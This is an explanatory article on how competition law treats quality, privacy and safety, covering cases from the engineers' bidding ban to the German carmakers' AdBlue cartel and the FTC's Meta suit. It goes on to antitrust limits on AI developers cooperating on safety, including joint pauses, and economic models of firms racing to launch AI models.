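# Non-price competition in antitrust and whether rivalry makes AI safer

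## How competition law counts quality and privacy

Non-price competition is rivalry between firms over anything other than price, such as quality, safety, privacy, variety or innovation. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, protects rivalry in general. Most of its cases concern prices, but courts and authorities accept that a firm can also hurt its customers by letting a product get worse. This matters for artificial intelligence because many AI products are free or cheap, and much of the worry about them concerns their safety. People disagree about whether rivalry among AI developers makes those products safer or more dangerous. Competition lawyers and economists have argued for decades about the more general question of how rivalry affects product features other than price.

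### What the law forbids

Rivals may not form a cartel, which is an agreement to stop competing, for instance by fixing prices or sharing out customers. A firm that already dominates a market may not abuse that position by shutting out rivals or, in the European Union and some other places, by exploiting its customers. The nearest US offence is monopolization, which requires a plaintiff to show that the firm has monopoly power and that it won or kept that power by means other than competing on the merits. It is legal to be large or to win a market with a better product. Firms also may not merge if the merger would substantially weaken competition.

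An authority that wants to block a merger or punish a firm needs a theory of harm, an account of how the merger or conduct would hurt competition and consumers. For example, it might argue that two merging firms are the only local suppliers of cement, that builders get lower prices by threatening to switch between them, and that prices will rise once the merger removes that option. The authority then has to find evidence for each step.

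US courts judge agreements between firms in two main ways. The per se rule condemns some agreements outright, especially price fixing, and defendants cannot argue that their price was reasonable. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff shows harm in some market, the defendants respond by showing a benefit, and the plaintiff may then argue that they could have achieved it with less harm. Plaintiffs find rule of reason cases much harder to win, so the choice of rule often decides the outcome. That choice matters a good deal for safety agreements between rivals.

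### When a worse product is a dearer one

If a buyer pays $40 for an electric kettle she values at $55, she gains $15, which economists call consumer surplus. Raising the price to $45 would cut that surplus to $10. Keeping the price at $40 but leaving out an automatic shut-off switch that she values at $5 would have the same effect, because the kettle would then be worth only $50 to her. Competition lawyers would say that removing the switch raises the quality-adjusted price by $5, although the sticker price stays the same.

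The loss is harder to calculate with more buyers. Someone who never leaves a kettle unattended might value the switch at 50 cents, and a third person may not know that kettles have one. A $5 price rise costs each of them $5 and they all notice it, whereas the missing switch costs them different amounts and the third buyer will not notice until the kettle boils dry.

National competition authorities met in 2013 at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to discuss how to assess quality. In the proceedings, *The Role and Measurement of Quality in Competition Analysis* (2013), the OECD secretariat lists the parts of quality as "durability, reliability, location, design and aesthetic appeal, performance and safety". This definition gives safety the same standing as aesthetic appeal.

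Economists divide such features into vertical differentiation, which covers those that every consumer agrees are good, and horizontal differentiation, which covers those that only some people want. The line between them can blur. In the secretariat's example, an elderly patient who has had chemotherapy before may prefer a weaker drug with milder side effects, even though effectiveness against cancer seems like something everyone would want. Safety is probably vertical, since nobody wants a kettle that is more likely to start a fire, but people differ a lot in what they would give up to lower the risk.

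Measurement becomes a legal problem when an authority defines a market, which it usually must do before it can call a firm dominant. The standard method is the SSNIP test, short for a small but significant, non-transitory increase in price. For example, the authority imagines that one firm owns every electric kettle brand and raises prices by about 5%. If so many customers would switch to stove-top kettles that the increase would be unprofitable, then stove-top kettles belong in the market too. Under the SSNDQ test, the authority instead asks whether customers would switch after a small but significant, non-transitory decrease in quality.

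Raymond Hartman, David Teece and two co-authors proposed a version of the market definition test in 1993 for industries with fast technical change. It replaced the 5% price rise with a 25% cut in a major performance attribute. Their main example was medical imaging. X-ray machines, ultrasound and magnetic resonance scanners differ so much in price that a 5% rise in one would move hardly any buyers to another. A price test would therefore put each in a separate market, even though their makers were competing on performance.

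Critics call the SSNDQ test unworkable. It is hard to define a scanner that is 25% worse, because image sharpness, speed and radiation dose are measured in different units and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Even the SSNIP test, which doesn't have this problem, is hard to run on real markets. The OECD secretariat added that competent investigators would have spotted the rivalry between scanners anyway, by talking to hospitals and reading company documents, and it judged the SSNDQ test more useful as a loose conceptual guide than as a tool. In *Considering non-price effects in merger control*, a later background note for the same committee, Mancini (2018) still saw a need for something like the test where products are free or the state sets prices.

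In practice, authorities rely on surveys, interviews and the firms' own files. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal US antitrust agencies, challenged the merger of the grocery chains Whole Foods and Wild Oats, it cited a Whole Foods executive's remark that each chain's local store would renovate when the other came to town. The remark was good evidence that the chains competed on quality, and the FTC could use it without measuring quality. There are also more quantitative methods, such as hedonic price models, which remove the part of a price difference that comes from quality, but participants at the 2013 meeting doubted that the necessary data would usually be available.

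Regulators sometimes have to put a number on quality. Ireland's aviation regulator cut Dublin Airport's permitted revenue per passenger by up to 3.5%, depending on how many service targets the airport missed. The targets covered security queues, clean washrooms and passengers' "feeling of being safe and secure", which measures perception rather than actual safety. The airline Ryanair complained that the regulator had never identified what good quality was.

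### Whether more competition improves quality

More competition generally pushes prices down, but the OECD secretariat found no such rule for quality, in theory or in the data. Rivals may try to outdo one another on quality, or they may cut it to pay for lower prices. Budget airlines cut it quite openly, although there is some evidence that they are more punctual than other airlines.

When buyers can see prices but not quality, a firm that spends money on quality gets nothing in return, and price competition drives quality down. Economists call this the market for lemons. Suppose a kettle's shut-off switch costs $3 to fit. A maker who fits it will lose sales to one who leaves it out and charges less, unless shoppers check for the switch or someone checks for them.

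The theory is much clearer where a regulator sets the price above cost. Lawrence White worked this out in 1972. Call the regulated price p and the cost of serving one customer c(q), which rises with quality q. A firm earns p − c(q) on each customer. It cannot cut p to win more customers, so it and its rivals raise q until c(q) = p and the profit is gone. If the regulator fixes an air fare at $200 and a bare flight costs $150, the airlines spend the other $50 on meals, legroom and half-empty planes. A monopolist under the same price rule would offer lower quality, because it has no rivals to take passengers from. Economists have since tested the prediction on hospitals, among other industries. Not all consumers benefit from the higher quality, though, because passengers who would have preferred a plain flight for $160 cannot buy one.

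Mancini describes two ways a merger can cause harm. The merged firm can let quality fall across its whole product range, or it can rearrange the range and drop products that used to compete with each other. The evidence is mixed. Studies of US airline mergers found more delays, cancellations, overbooked flights and mishandled bags. But in American radio, the variety of formats increased between 1993 and 1997 while a standard index of concentration rose by nearly 65%, presumably because an owner of two stations does not want them competing for the same listeners. A later study of radio mergers found that owners did make their own stations less alike, but also made them more like competitors' stations, so the market as a whole gained no variety.

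Economists are similarly divided over innovation. Joseph Schumpeter's followers think firms need some shelter from competition to afford risky research, while Kenneth Arrow's think a sheltered firm will collect its profits without innovating. Mancini concludes that authorities have to assess each case individually, which is sensible but gives a firm planning a merger little guidance.

### Privacy, from merger reviews to the German Facebook case

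Merger reviews that look beyond price mostly deal with innovation and quality. Mancini treats privacy as a proposed third dimension, and in 2018 found few merger cases that mentioned it. When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it noted that messaging firms were adding features to meet users' privacy concerns. Even BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, cites the case in its submission *Quality considerations in the zero-price economy* (2018) as proof that free services already compete on privacy.

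Two years later the Commission reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn and went further. It sent questionnaires to social networks and concluded that privacy was an important parameter of competition among professional networks and a "driver of consumer choice". Mancini summarises its theory of harm as foreclosure, meaning that the merged firm might squeeze out rivals. Some of those rivals protected privacy better than LinkedIn did, so users would have lost the more private option. The Commission attached remedies to prevent this.

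Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, went further in a 2019 case that involved no merger. Facebook let people use its network only if they agreed that it could combine their Facebook data with data about them from other websites. The authority found that this broke data protection rules and was also an exploitative abuse of dominance, according to the OECD background note *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026). The concern in the LinkedIn case was that users might lose the privacy that rivals offered if they lost those rivals, whereas here a dominant firm imposed the loss of privacy on its users as an unfair term. Germany's Federal Court of Justice backed the authority, holding that Facebook had restricted its users' freedom of choice and that such a restriction could amount to abuse.

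The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court asked the EU Court of Justice how breaches of data protection rules should affect a competition case. In July 2023, in case C-252/21, the Court of Justice answered that a competition authority may consider whether a firm complies with other laws when it assesses an abuse. The authority must cooperate sincerely with the regulators in charge of those laws and must not undermine them. An authority can therefore use a privacy breach as part of its case, but not every breach is a competition offence.

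### The FTC's case against Meta

An American court was harder to persuade. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, at the end of 2020, alleging that it held a monopoly in "personal social networking" and had kept it by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Facebook and Instagram have always been free, so the agency could not point to a price rise. It argued instead that Meta had raised the quality-adjusted price by making the apps worse. It said they carried more advertisements, users thought less of them, and Meta had neglected the posts from friends and family that people said they wanted.

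On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta on the facts in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. But he accepted that a market can be defined by changes in quality. For free apps, he wrote, the market test becomes whether a firm that controlled both Facebook and Instagram would profit by making them about 5% worse than they would be under competition. This is effectively the SSNDQ test.

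There were more advertisements, but users increasingly bought things through them, which suggested to the judge that the advertisements had improved. The opinion surveys seemed to follow the news. Scores rose when Mark Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they varied between countries where the apps were identical. Facebook had also run an experiment in which it showed some users 20% more of their friends' posts and others 20% fewer, and time spent on the app barely changed. Instagram users who had Reels, a feed of short videos mostly from strangers, spent almost 50% more time on the app than a control group without it. The judge also found that people treat TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for Meta's apps, and that Meta had no monopoly in a market that included them.

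The judge acknowledged the weak spot in this reasoning. The apps may have improved over ten years and still be worse than they would have been with stronger rivals, and a theory of harm depends on that comparison with stronger rivals. He called direct proof of it "elusive" and did not pursue it further. Time spent is also an odd measure of some kinds of quality. It shows what holds people's attention, so a loss of privacy or a safety defect that users never find out about would not change it.

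The FTC announced on 20 January 2026 that it would appeal (Associated Press, 2026). Meta responded in August that friends' posts had become a small fraction of what its users see (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In early October, the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

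### Whether this is a job for competition law

Mancini lists several ways weak competition might harm privacy. A merged firm could collect more data because users have no alternative. Two firms could pool their records to work out which customers will pay more. Firms in a concentrated market could also tacitly agree not to compete on privacy.

The main objection is that people seldom know what data they hand over, so they probably do not choose products on that basis, and few firms advertise it. Maureen Ohlhausen and Alexander Okuliar argued in 2015 that worries about merged datasets belong to consumer protection, and that blocking a merger may achieve nothing if the two firms can combine their data through a broker. The best argument on this side seems to be BIAC's, that the value of privacy does not depend on the market power of whoever collects the data, so any kind of data that deserves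 protection should be protected from small firms as well.

Mancini replies that uniformly poor privacy may itself result from weak competition, so an authority that sees no firm offering better privacy should not conclude that nobody wants it. This is right, but it does not really answer BIAC, because competition law can be relevant to privacy and still be the wrong law to rely on.

According to the June 2026 OECD note, competition policy deals with supply-side failures caused by market power, while consumer policy protects individuals directly from misleading or unfair practices and unsafe products. The same conduct can fall under either. In 2018, Italy's competition authority, which enforces both kinds of law, challenged Facebook's data sharing as an aggressive commercial practice under the country's consumer code, and it did not need a theory of dominance.

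The note treats product safety mainly as a consumer issue but links it to competition. A firm that cuts corners on safety can undercut one that pays for testing and careful design, so enforcing safety rules also protects honest competitors. But strict rules are easier for large incumbents to afford than for small entrants, and can leave a market with fewer firms.

### Harm to users and harm to third parties

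The harm discussed so far falls on users, who chose the bad product themselves. Harm to third parties, which economists call an externality, falls on people outside the sale. A kettle fire can cause both kinds of harm if it spreads to the flat next door.

Suppose leaving out the shut-off switch saves the maker $3 per kettle and adds $8 to neighbours' expected fire damage. The maker cuts the price by $2. The careful buyer who valued the switch at 50 cents is $1.50 better off, the maker is $1 better off, and the neighbours are $8 worse off. Under a consumer-harm test, this is an improvement. Competition would speed up the switch's removal, since any maker who keeps it has to charge more than its rivals for something its customers hardly value.

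The methods described above all measure customers' choices or preferences, and the neighbours are not customers. The SSNDQ test measures whether customers would switch, while surveys and sales data record what buyers want. Mancini warns authorities against counting features that consumers "should" care about but do not, and concedes that a feature can matter a great deal to welfare without driving anyone's choice. That concession covers consumers who overlook something important to themselves, which better information might correct. Better information would not help the neighbours, because a buyer who knew everything about the fire risk to them could still choose the cheaper kettle.

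AI products can harm both customers and third parties. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms its user, who can switch to another product after finding out. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers harms patients who never chose the product, while the criminal who did choose it may be satisfied. Liability and safety regulation can shift the cost of such harm to the developer, whose prices then reflect it, and customers do respond to prices.

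## What courts and competition authorities have said about safety and AI

If competition can reduce safety, an obvious remedy is for rivals to agree to stop cutting it. American engineers made this argument in court in the 1970s and lost.

### The engineers' safety defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members. From 1964 its code of ethics forbade them to give clients any figures that would let them compare engineers on price. A client had to pick an engineer on background and reputation, and only then negotiate a fee. If the talks failed, the client could negotiate with another engineer. The federal government sued in 1972.

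The society admitted the facts and defended the ban as a safety measure. It argued that good design takes expensive testing and calculation, and that an engineer who has to submit the lowest bid will skimp on them and put the public at risk. The trial court did not examine whether competition had led to worse engineering, because it considered the ban illegal either way.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court held that even under the rule of reason, judges may only ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The ban could remove the temptation to skimp only by keeping fees up, so the society was really arguing that competition itself was harmful. Congress had already settled that question when it passed the Sherman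 Act, the main US antitrust statute. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people, and the Court said that exempting dangerous goods would amount to repealing the Act. An industry that wants an exemption has to ask Congress, which has given them to farm cooperatives and insurers, among others.

The Court left some room for caution about price. A client may decide that safety matters more than a low bid, and an engineer acting alone may refuse to quote before understanding the job. Congress told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the society's code required. But the engineers could not impose that choice on every client. In a footnote, the Court added that lower courts had upheld some marketing restrictions related to product safety. Those restrictions had no anticompetitive effect, and they served the seller's main purpose, which was to protect the public from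 harm or the seller from liability.

The opinion is poor evidence on whether competition makes products safer. The justices presumed that it generally does and said the statute barred them from looking into exceptions. Their presumption was also about bargains between buyers and sellers, but an unsafe product can harm other people too, such as drivers on a bridge that someone else commissioned.

### Carmakers and cleaner exhausts

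The engineers claimed to be protecting safety, but in two other cases, one settled in 1969 and one decided in 2021, the authorities accused carmakers of cooperating to hold back cleaner technology.

The US government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes. The Justice Department then accused them of "hindering and delaying" those devices from as far back as 1953, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing the devices, and in buying patents on them. A grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment.

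The parties in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* settled in 1969 after eight months of negotiation. Several states, counties and cities objected because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped them claim triple damages, but the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to let them intervene. The carmakers admitted nothing, so the settlement does not establish that they conspired.

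The original decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court later relaxed the decree. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed the companies to do joint research and file joint statements with regulators, but not to agree to delay installing an emission-control device.

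The European case ended in a finding because the companies acknowledged their part in the collusion. Many diesel cars remove nitrogen oxides by injecting urea, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. According to the Commission announcement reprinted in EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*, they could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required but colluded to avoid competing to do so.

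The Commission fined Volkswagen €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The law firm Reed Smith noted in *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) that the Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development as a cartel. The Commission cut every fine by 20% because the theory of harm was new.

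The Commission's competition department also wrote to the carmakers about cooperation it did not intend to take action against. In the letter, part of the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the department cleared a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, a shared software platform and a common lobbying position on future emissions laws. It also cleared joint minimum quality requirements for parts, because each company stayed free to demand more. Another law firm, Bird & Bird, says in *How could this happen* that the Commission had to publish the letter because it was so unclear which parts of the cooperation were legal.

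These cases suggest that rivals may agree on a minimum level of quality, provided that each can exceed it, but may not agree on a maximum or agree not to disclose which of them does better. In *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (April 2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ruled against carmakers that had agreed to limit what they advertised about recycling. An agreement among AI developers not to advertise their safety records would probably get a similar response.

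The European Commission described the German carmakers' offence as restricting competition on features that matter to customers, and its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, complained that buyers had lost the chance to choose a less polluting car, as DW reported in *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Exhaust fumes mostly harm people outside the car. The decision may well have helped people who breathe city air, but through buyers' choices.

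An agreement that raises safety is harder to judge under antitrust law. Suppose all kettle makers agreed to fit an automatic shut-off switch. The agreement sets a minimum standard, since any maker could still fit a better switch, but it also takes the cheaper kettle off the market. The Commission's letter suggests some tolerance for minimum standards, though the ones it cleared covered only parts of an exhaust system. An American court would ask how the agreement helps competition, and would not count fewer fires in neighbours' homes as an answer. The makers might argue that shoppers cannot tell a good switch from a bad one, so a common standard lets honest firms compete. Their safest course legally would be to persuade the government to require the switch.

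### How authorities describe competition in AI

Competition authorities have published a good deal about AI markets, mostly about who controls chips, data, cloud computing and access to customers. When they discuss quality, they usually mean how well a model performs.

The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* measures the quality of language models by an index of scores on common industry benchmarks and compares it with price. The quality-adjusted price fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. Eight developers now offer the best performance available at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and they seldom keep that position for more than a few months. These figures are good evidence of rivalry over capability and price.

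A price index adjusted for benchmark scores reflects a safety improvement only if the improvement also raises those scores. A developer who removed material on cyberattacks from its training data might get a model that was slightly worse at programming, which the index would record as a price rise.

In its brief, the OECD discusses safety as a possible barrier to adoption. It warns that security, safety and operational risks could make businesses slower to use AI and push them towards large firms that bundle AI with security products. If these risks do deter customers, developers have a commercial reason to address them, at least where the customers themselves would bear the harm.

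The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has taken a broader view of what AI companies compete on. In December 2025 it published a study of AI's energy and environmental impact, which Mondaq's *French competition authority's new thinking* summarises as treating energy access and use as key parameters of competition. This is an interesting precedent for safety because some of the harm from energy use falls on outsiders, as with unsafe AI. But an AI company pays for its electricity, so it has a reason to save energy even if its customers do not care. It has less reason to prevent harm to strangers unless the law makes it pay for that harm.

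The authority opened an inquiry into chatbots in January 2026, which it announced in *Conversational agents* (2026). Its opinion, published that July as *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), covers AI agents more generally. The authority estimates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the world market in May 2026. Since the underlying models no longer always set products apart, it expects competition to shift towards the quality of answers, which it calls an important parameter. It defines quality as relevance to the request and fit with its context, which leaves out the people whom an answer might be used to harm.

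According to the opinion, many people use several AI agents, which limits lock-in, but an agent that has stored a long history of someone's preferences is hard to replace. The authority wants users to be able to take their data with them when they switch and to compare products properly. For shopping by AI agents, it recommends technical standards that are as open as security and reliability allow.

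The economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, cite reports on AI from the Portuguese, French, British and Japanese authorities, and observe that none had systematically examined how competition and AI safety affect each other. They suggest that authorities may think AI safety is outside their job, or may be more concerned with helping their own countries keep up in a global race. The first reason cannot fully explain the omission, because the OECD's 2013 definition of quality includes safety, and a product that harms its users is a fairly ordinary subject for a competition case.

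The newer documents do little to fill the gap. The OECD brief has one short passage on safety. The summary of the French opinion concentrates on access to users, visibility, lock-in and the risk that advertising will distort answers. Distorted answers could harm users, but that is a different question from whether rivalry leads developers to release dangerous systems.

The FTC has approached AI safety through consumer protection. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. The same section of the FTC Act also bans unfair methods of competition, but the two bans require different evidence. A developer that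 advertises safety tests it never runs deceives customers whatever its market share. To bring an antitrust case over the missing tests, the FTC would have to connect them to an agreement between rivals or to the company's market power.

### Cooperation among AI developers

AI developers already cooperate on safety to some extent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to share some information as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the lawyer Nicholas Felstead analyzed how US antitrust law might treat such arrangements and some more ambitious ones.

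Shared testing is the easiest case, because companies that design tests together or try to break each other's models have not agreed to sell less or charge more. Felstead expects most such work to survive under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research carried out under a contract. Companies that notify the authorities can also limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. Informal cooperation between researchers without a contract may not qualify.

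Whether an information exchange harms competition depends on what the companies tell each other. A description of a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards is useful to every developer and reveals little about anyone's business plans. Sharing release dates and prices is riskier, because firms that know each other's plans can compete less hard without agreeing to. Sometimes the two kinds of information can't be separated. If one developer tells another that its next model failed a test for help with biological weapons and will launch three months late, the second developer learns about a danger that its own model may share. It also learns that it has three more months before the new model competes with its own, which it could use to do more testing or to charge customers more.

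A joint pause carries the most legal risk because agreements to hold back products restrict output, and courts usually condemn such agreements under the per se rule. Felstead considers four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| Version | What the developers do | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little concern, because nobody has agreed to anything |
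| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause if any party's model fails a test | Considerable risk of per se condemnation |
| Mutual auditor | Each promises the same auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | May still count as a joint restriction, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | They obey a law or regulation | No violation |

The argument for the rule of reason comes from a college football case. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule to the NCAA's restrictions because teams have to agree on rules before there can be a game to sell. AI developers could similarly argue that customers will not trust the technology without common safety rules, and the OECD's warning about adoption would support that argument. But even under the rule of reason, *Professional Engineers* would require the developers to show that the pause helped competition,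 not just that the model was dangerous. That would be especially difficult if the danger was to third parties and customers were eager to buy.

OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, and Felstead thinks the arrangement might then become an unlawful agreement. Developers who agreed on a minimum price to pay for safety research would face greater legal risk, because that is price fixing.

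### The withdrawn guidelines and the case for a safe harbour

In 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines for companies planning to work with a rival. The agencies explained when they would apply the rule of reason and described "safety zones" in which they would presume a collaboration lawful. One covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered research where at least three independent efforts could substitute for the joint one.

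The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration. Losing the safety zones probably matters little to the leading AI developers, because the French market share figures suggest that two or three of them together would often have exceeded the 20% limit for a safety zone. The guidelines' broader assurance that the rule of reason would apply to restrictions reasonably necessary to a beneficial joint project was more useful to them.

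In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Felstead wants new guidelines with an express safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least a commitment to apply the rule of reason. He would also amend the 1993 Act to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, last a limited time and remain open to review. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. It would exempt exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models, but the agencies could still seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct.

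Guidelines would be quicker to adopt than a statute but weaker. They do not bind private plaintiffs, who bring most US antitrust suits, and a new administration can change enforcement priorities.

There is a reasonable case against a safe harbour. Felstead expects most safety cooperation to be lawful already, so a broad exemption would make the biggest difference to agreements that are currently unlawful, such as joint pauses. The European carmakers' cartel grew out of legitimate technical meetings, and an exemption would give AI developers a similar setting with less supervision. A pause could also hold back a developer whose model had passed its tests. If the three largest companies all took part, few competitors would remain outside the agreement to put pressure on them.

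It is also unclear how much antitrust law is deterring companies from cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the OpenAI and Anthropic tests took place the same year, both after the guidelines were withdrawn. Those tests covered only public models, so the companies may have held back from deeper cooperation, as Felstead believes. But a company that is unsure can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. Felstead suggests that AI developers have not asked because the department might decline to answer and leave them more exposed.

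A narrow antitrust exemption for warnings about specific dangers seems worthwhile, since it would be fairly hard to use bug reports to coordinate a cartel. An agreed pause is much harder to police, because the extra months of testing that make it attractive for safety also give every company a break from new rival products.

The White House accord of September 2026 brought the government into this kind of coordination. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Hiring an auditor does not restrict any company's output. Felstead's concern about a mutual auditor arises when one company promises to pause because another company's model has failed. If the companies made such promises, the accord would probably not protect them as a legal requirement would,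 because its commitments are voluntary. The Justice Department sued the American carmakers even though the government had also encouraged them to cooperate.

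## Economic models of rivalry and AI safety

A joint pause is worth its legal risk only if rivalry would otherwise make developers release AI systems too early. Economists built several models of this in 2026 and got different answers, largely because they assumed different things about who gets hurt and what a firm gains by being first. Most of the models assume a few identical firms that care only about profit. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real AI companies.

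### Launching now or testing first

Choi and colleagues imagine two firms, each with a finished AI model, and two periods. A firm can launch in the first period, or spend that period testing and decide in the second. An unsafe model causes a catastrophe when it reaches the market, and its maker then withdraws it. The firms' choices depend mainly on five numbers:

- λ is the chance that a firm's model is unsafe.
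- L is the firm's liability, the amount it pays if its model causes a catastrophe.
- δ is the weight of second-period profits relative to first-period profits.
- k is the market share that a firm keeps if it launched alone and its rival joins later. It lies between ½ and 1, and k − ½ is the first-mover advantage.
- ρ is the correlation between the two firms' risks. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 the models are either both safe or both unsafe.

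A firm with a safe model and no rival earns 1 per period, and every other amount is a multiple of that. If both firms are in the market, each has half the customers, so it earns half the profit or pays half the liability.

If λ = 0.3 and L = 3, a firm that launches alone expects a first-period payoff of Es = (1 − λ) − λL = 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Suppose also that testing is perfect, so a firm that waits will know for certain whether its model is safe. An early launch then costs the two firms an expected 0.2 in total, and they learn nothing from it that testing would not have shown. Their combined profit is highest if both wait.

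But a firm that launches alone also gains customers at its rival's expense. The expected gain from pre-emption is Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½), where (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) is the probability that both models are safe. The first-mover advantage matters only in that case, because otherwise the firms never share the second-period market. With λ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the probability is 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.6.

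If the rival waits, launching changes a firm's profit by Es + Ep. If the rival launches, joining it changes the firm's profit by Es/2 + Ep, because the two split the first-period loss. With δ = 1, the model gives these profits for one firm:

| | k = 0.6 | k = 0.75 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from pre-emption, Ep | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Rival waits: profit from waiting | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
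| Rival waits: profit from launching | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Rival launches: profit from waiting | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Rival launches: profit from launching | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Outcome | Both wait | Both wait or both launch | Both launch |

At k = 0.6, a firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does. At k = 0.9, a firm always earns more by launching, which produces a race to the bottom: both firms launch and earn 0.30 each, when they could have earned 0.40 each by waiting. At k = 0.75, each firm does best by copying the other, so both waiting and both launching are equilibria, where neither firm wants to change its choice alone. Choi and colleagues attribute the bad equilibrium, in which both launch, to fear of missing out.

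Correlation makes a race more likely. At k = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, Ep is about 0.18 and the firms are in the middle case, where either outcome is possible. If ρ rises to 1, the chance that both models are safe rises from about 0.6 to 0.7. Ep becomes 0.21, which exceeds the 0.2 loss from launching alone, so both firms are certain to launch. A firm whose model has the same flaws as its rival's can't hope that the rival will fail while it succeeds. If its own model is safe, it will face a competitor, so it wants to win customers early. Choi and colleagues think this is relevant to AI because developers build on similar methods.

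The benchmark is joint profit, which the rivals could reach only by agreeing on timing. The best joint plan treats both firms alike, so neither would have to pay the other. In the middle case, each firm will wait if it believes the other will. At k = 0.9, a promise to wait is not enough, because a firm that broke it would earn 0.44 instead of 0.40.

Joint profit also leaves out the effects on customers and everyone else. Choi and colleagues show that if the two periods count equally and the social harm is large enough, a race that lowers the firms' joint profit is also bad for society. The firms and the public then both benefit from delay, although antitrust law may still forbid the firms to coordinate it.

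### Waiting for the rival to go first

Rivalry can also cause too much delay, at least from the firms' point of view. Suppose λ = 0.3, L = 3 and δ = 1 as before, but the models share every flaw (ρ = 1), the tests catch only 85% of unsafe models, and the first mover keeps just 55% of the market. Both firms would then learn from one launch whether the technology is safe, which the tests can't fully establish.

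If one firm launched and the other watched, they would earn 0.50 in total, against 0.45 if both waited. But the firm that launched would get only 0.185, less than the 0.225 it gets when both wait, while the one that watched would get 0.315. So neither goes first. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but in their model there is not too little entry when the social harm is large.

The economic model also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm. That is roughly true of a chatbot on a company's own servers, but false for an AI model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are free to download.

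### How much liability is enough

These results depend heavily on L. In the example, a firm that expected to pay nothing for a catastrophe would have Es = 0.7 and launch immediately, with or without a rival.

Choi and colleagues work out the right liability for a monopolist. In their model, C is the benefit to consumers from a safe model and D is the total harm to society from an unsafe one, both as multiples of the firm's profit. The firm weighs a profit of 1 against a liability of L, while society weighs a benefit of 1 + C against a harm of D. They reach the same decision when the ratio of loss to gain is the same for both, so L = D/(1 + C). If consumers gain three times the firm's profit and an unsafe model does harm equal to 12 times that profit, liability should be 12/4 = 3 times the profit. Making the firm pay for all the harm would leave it too cautious, because it would collect only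 a quarter of the benefit.

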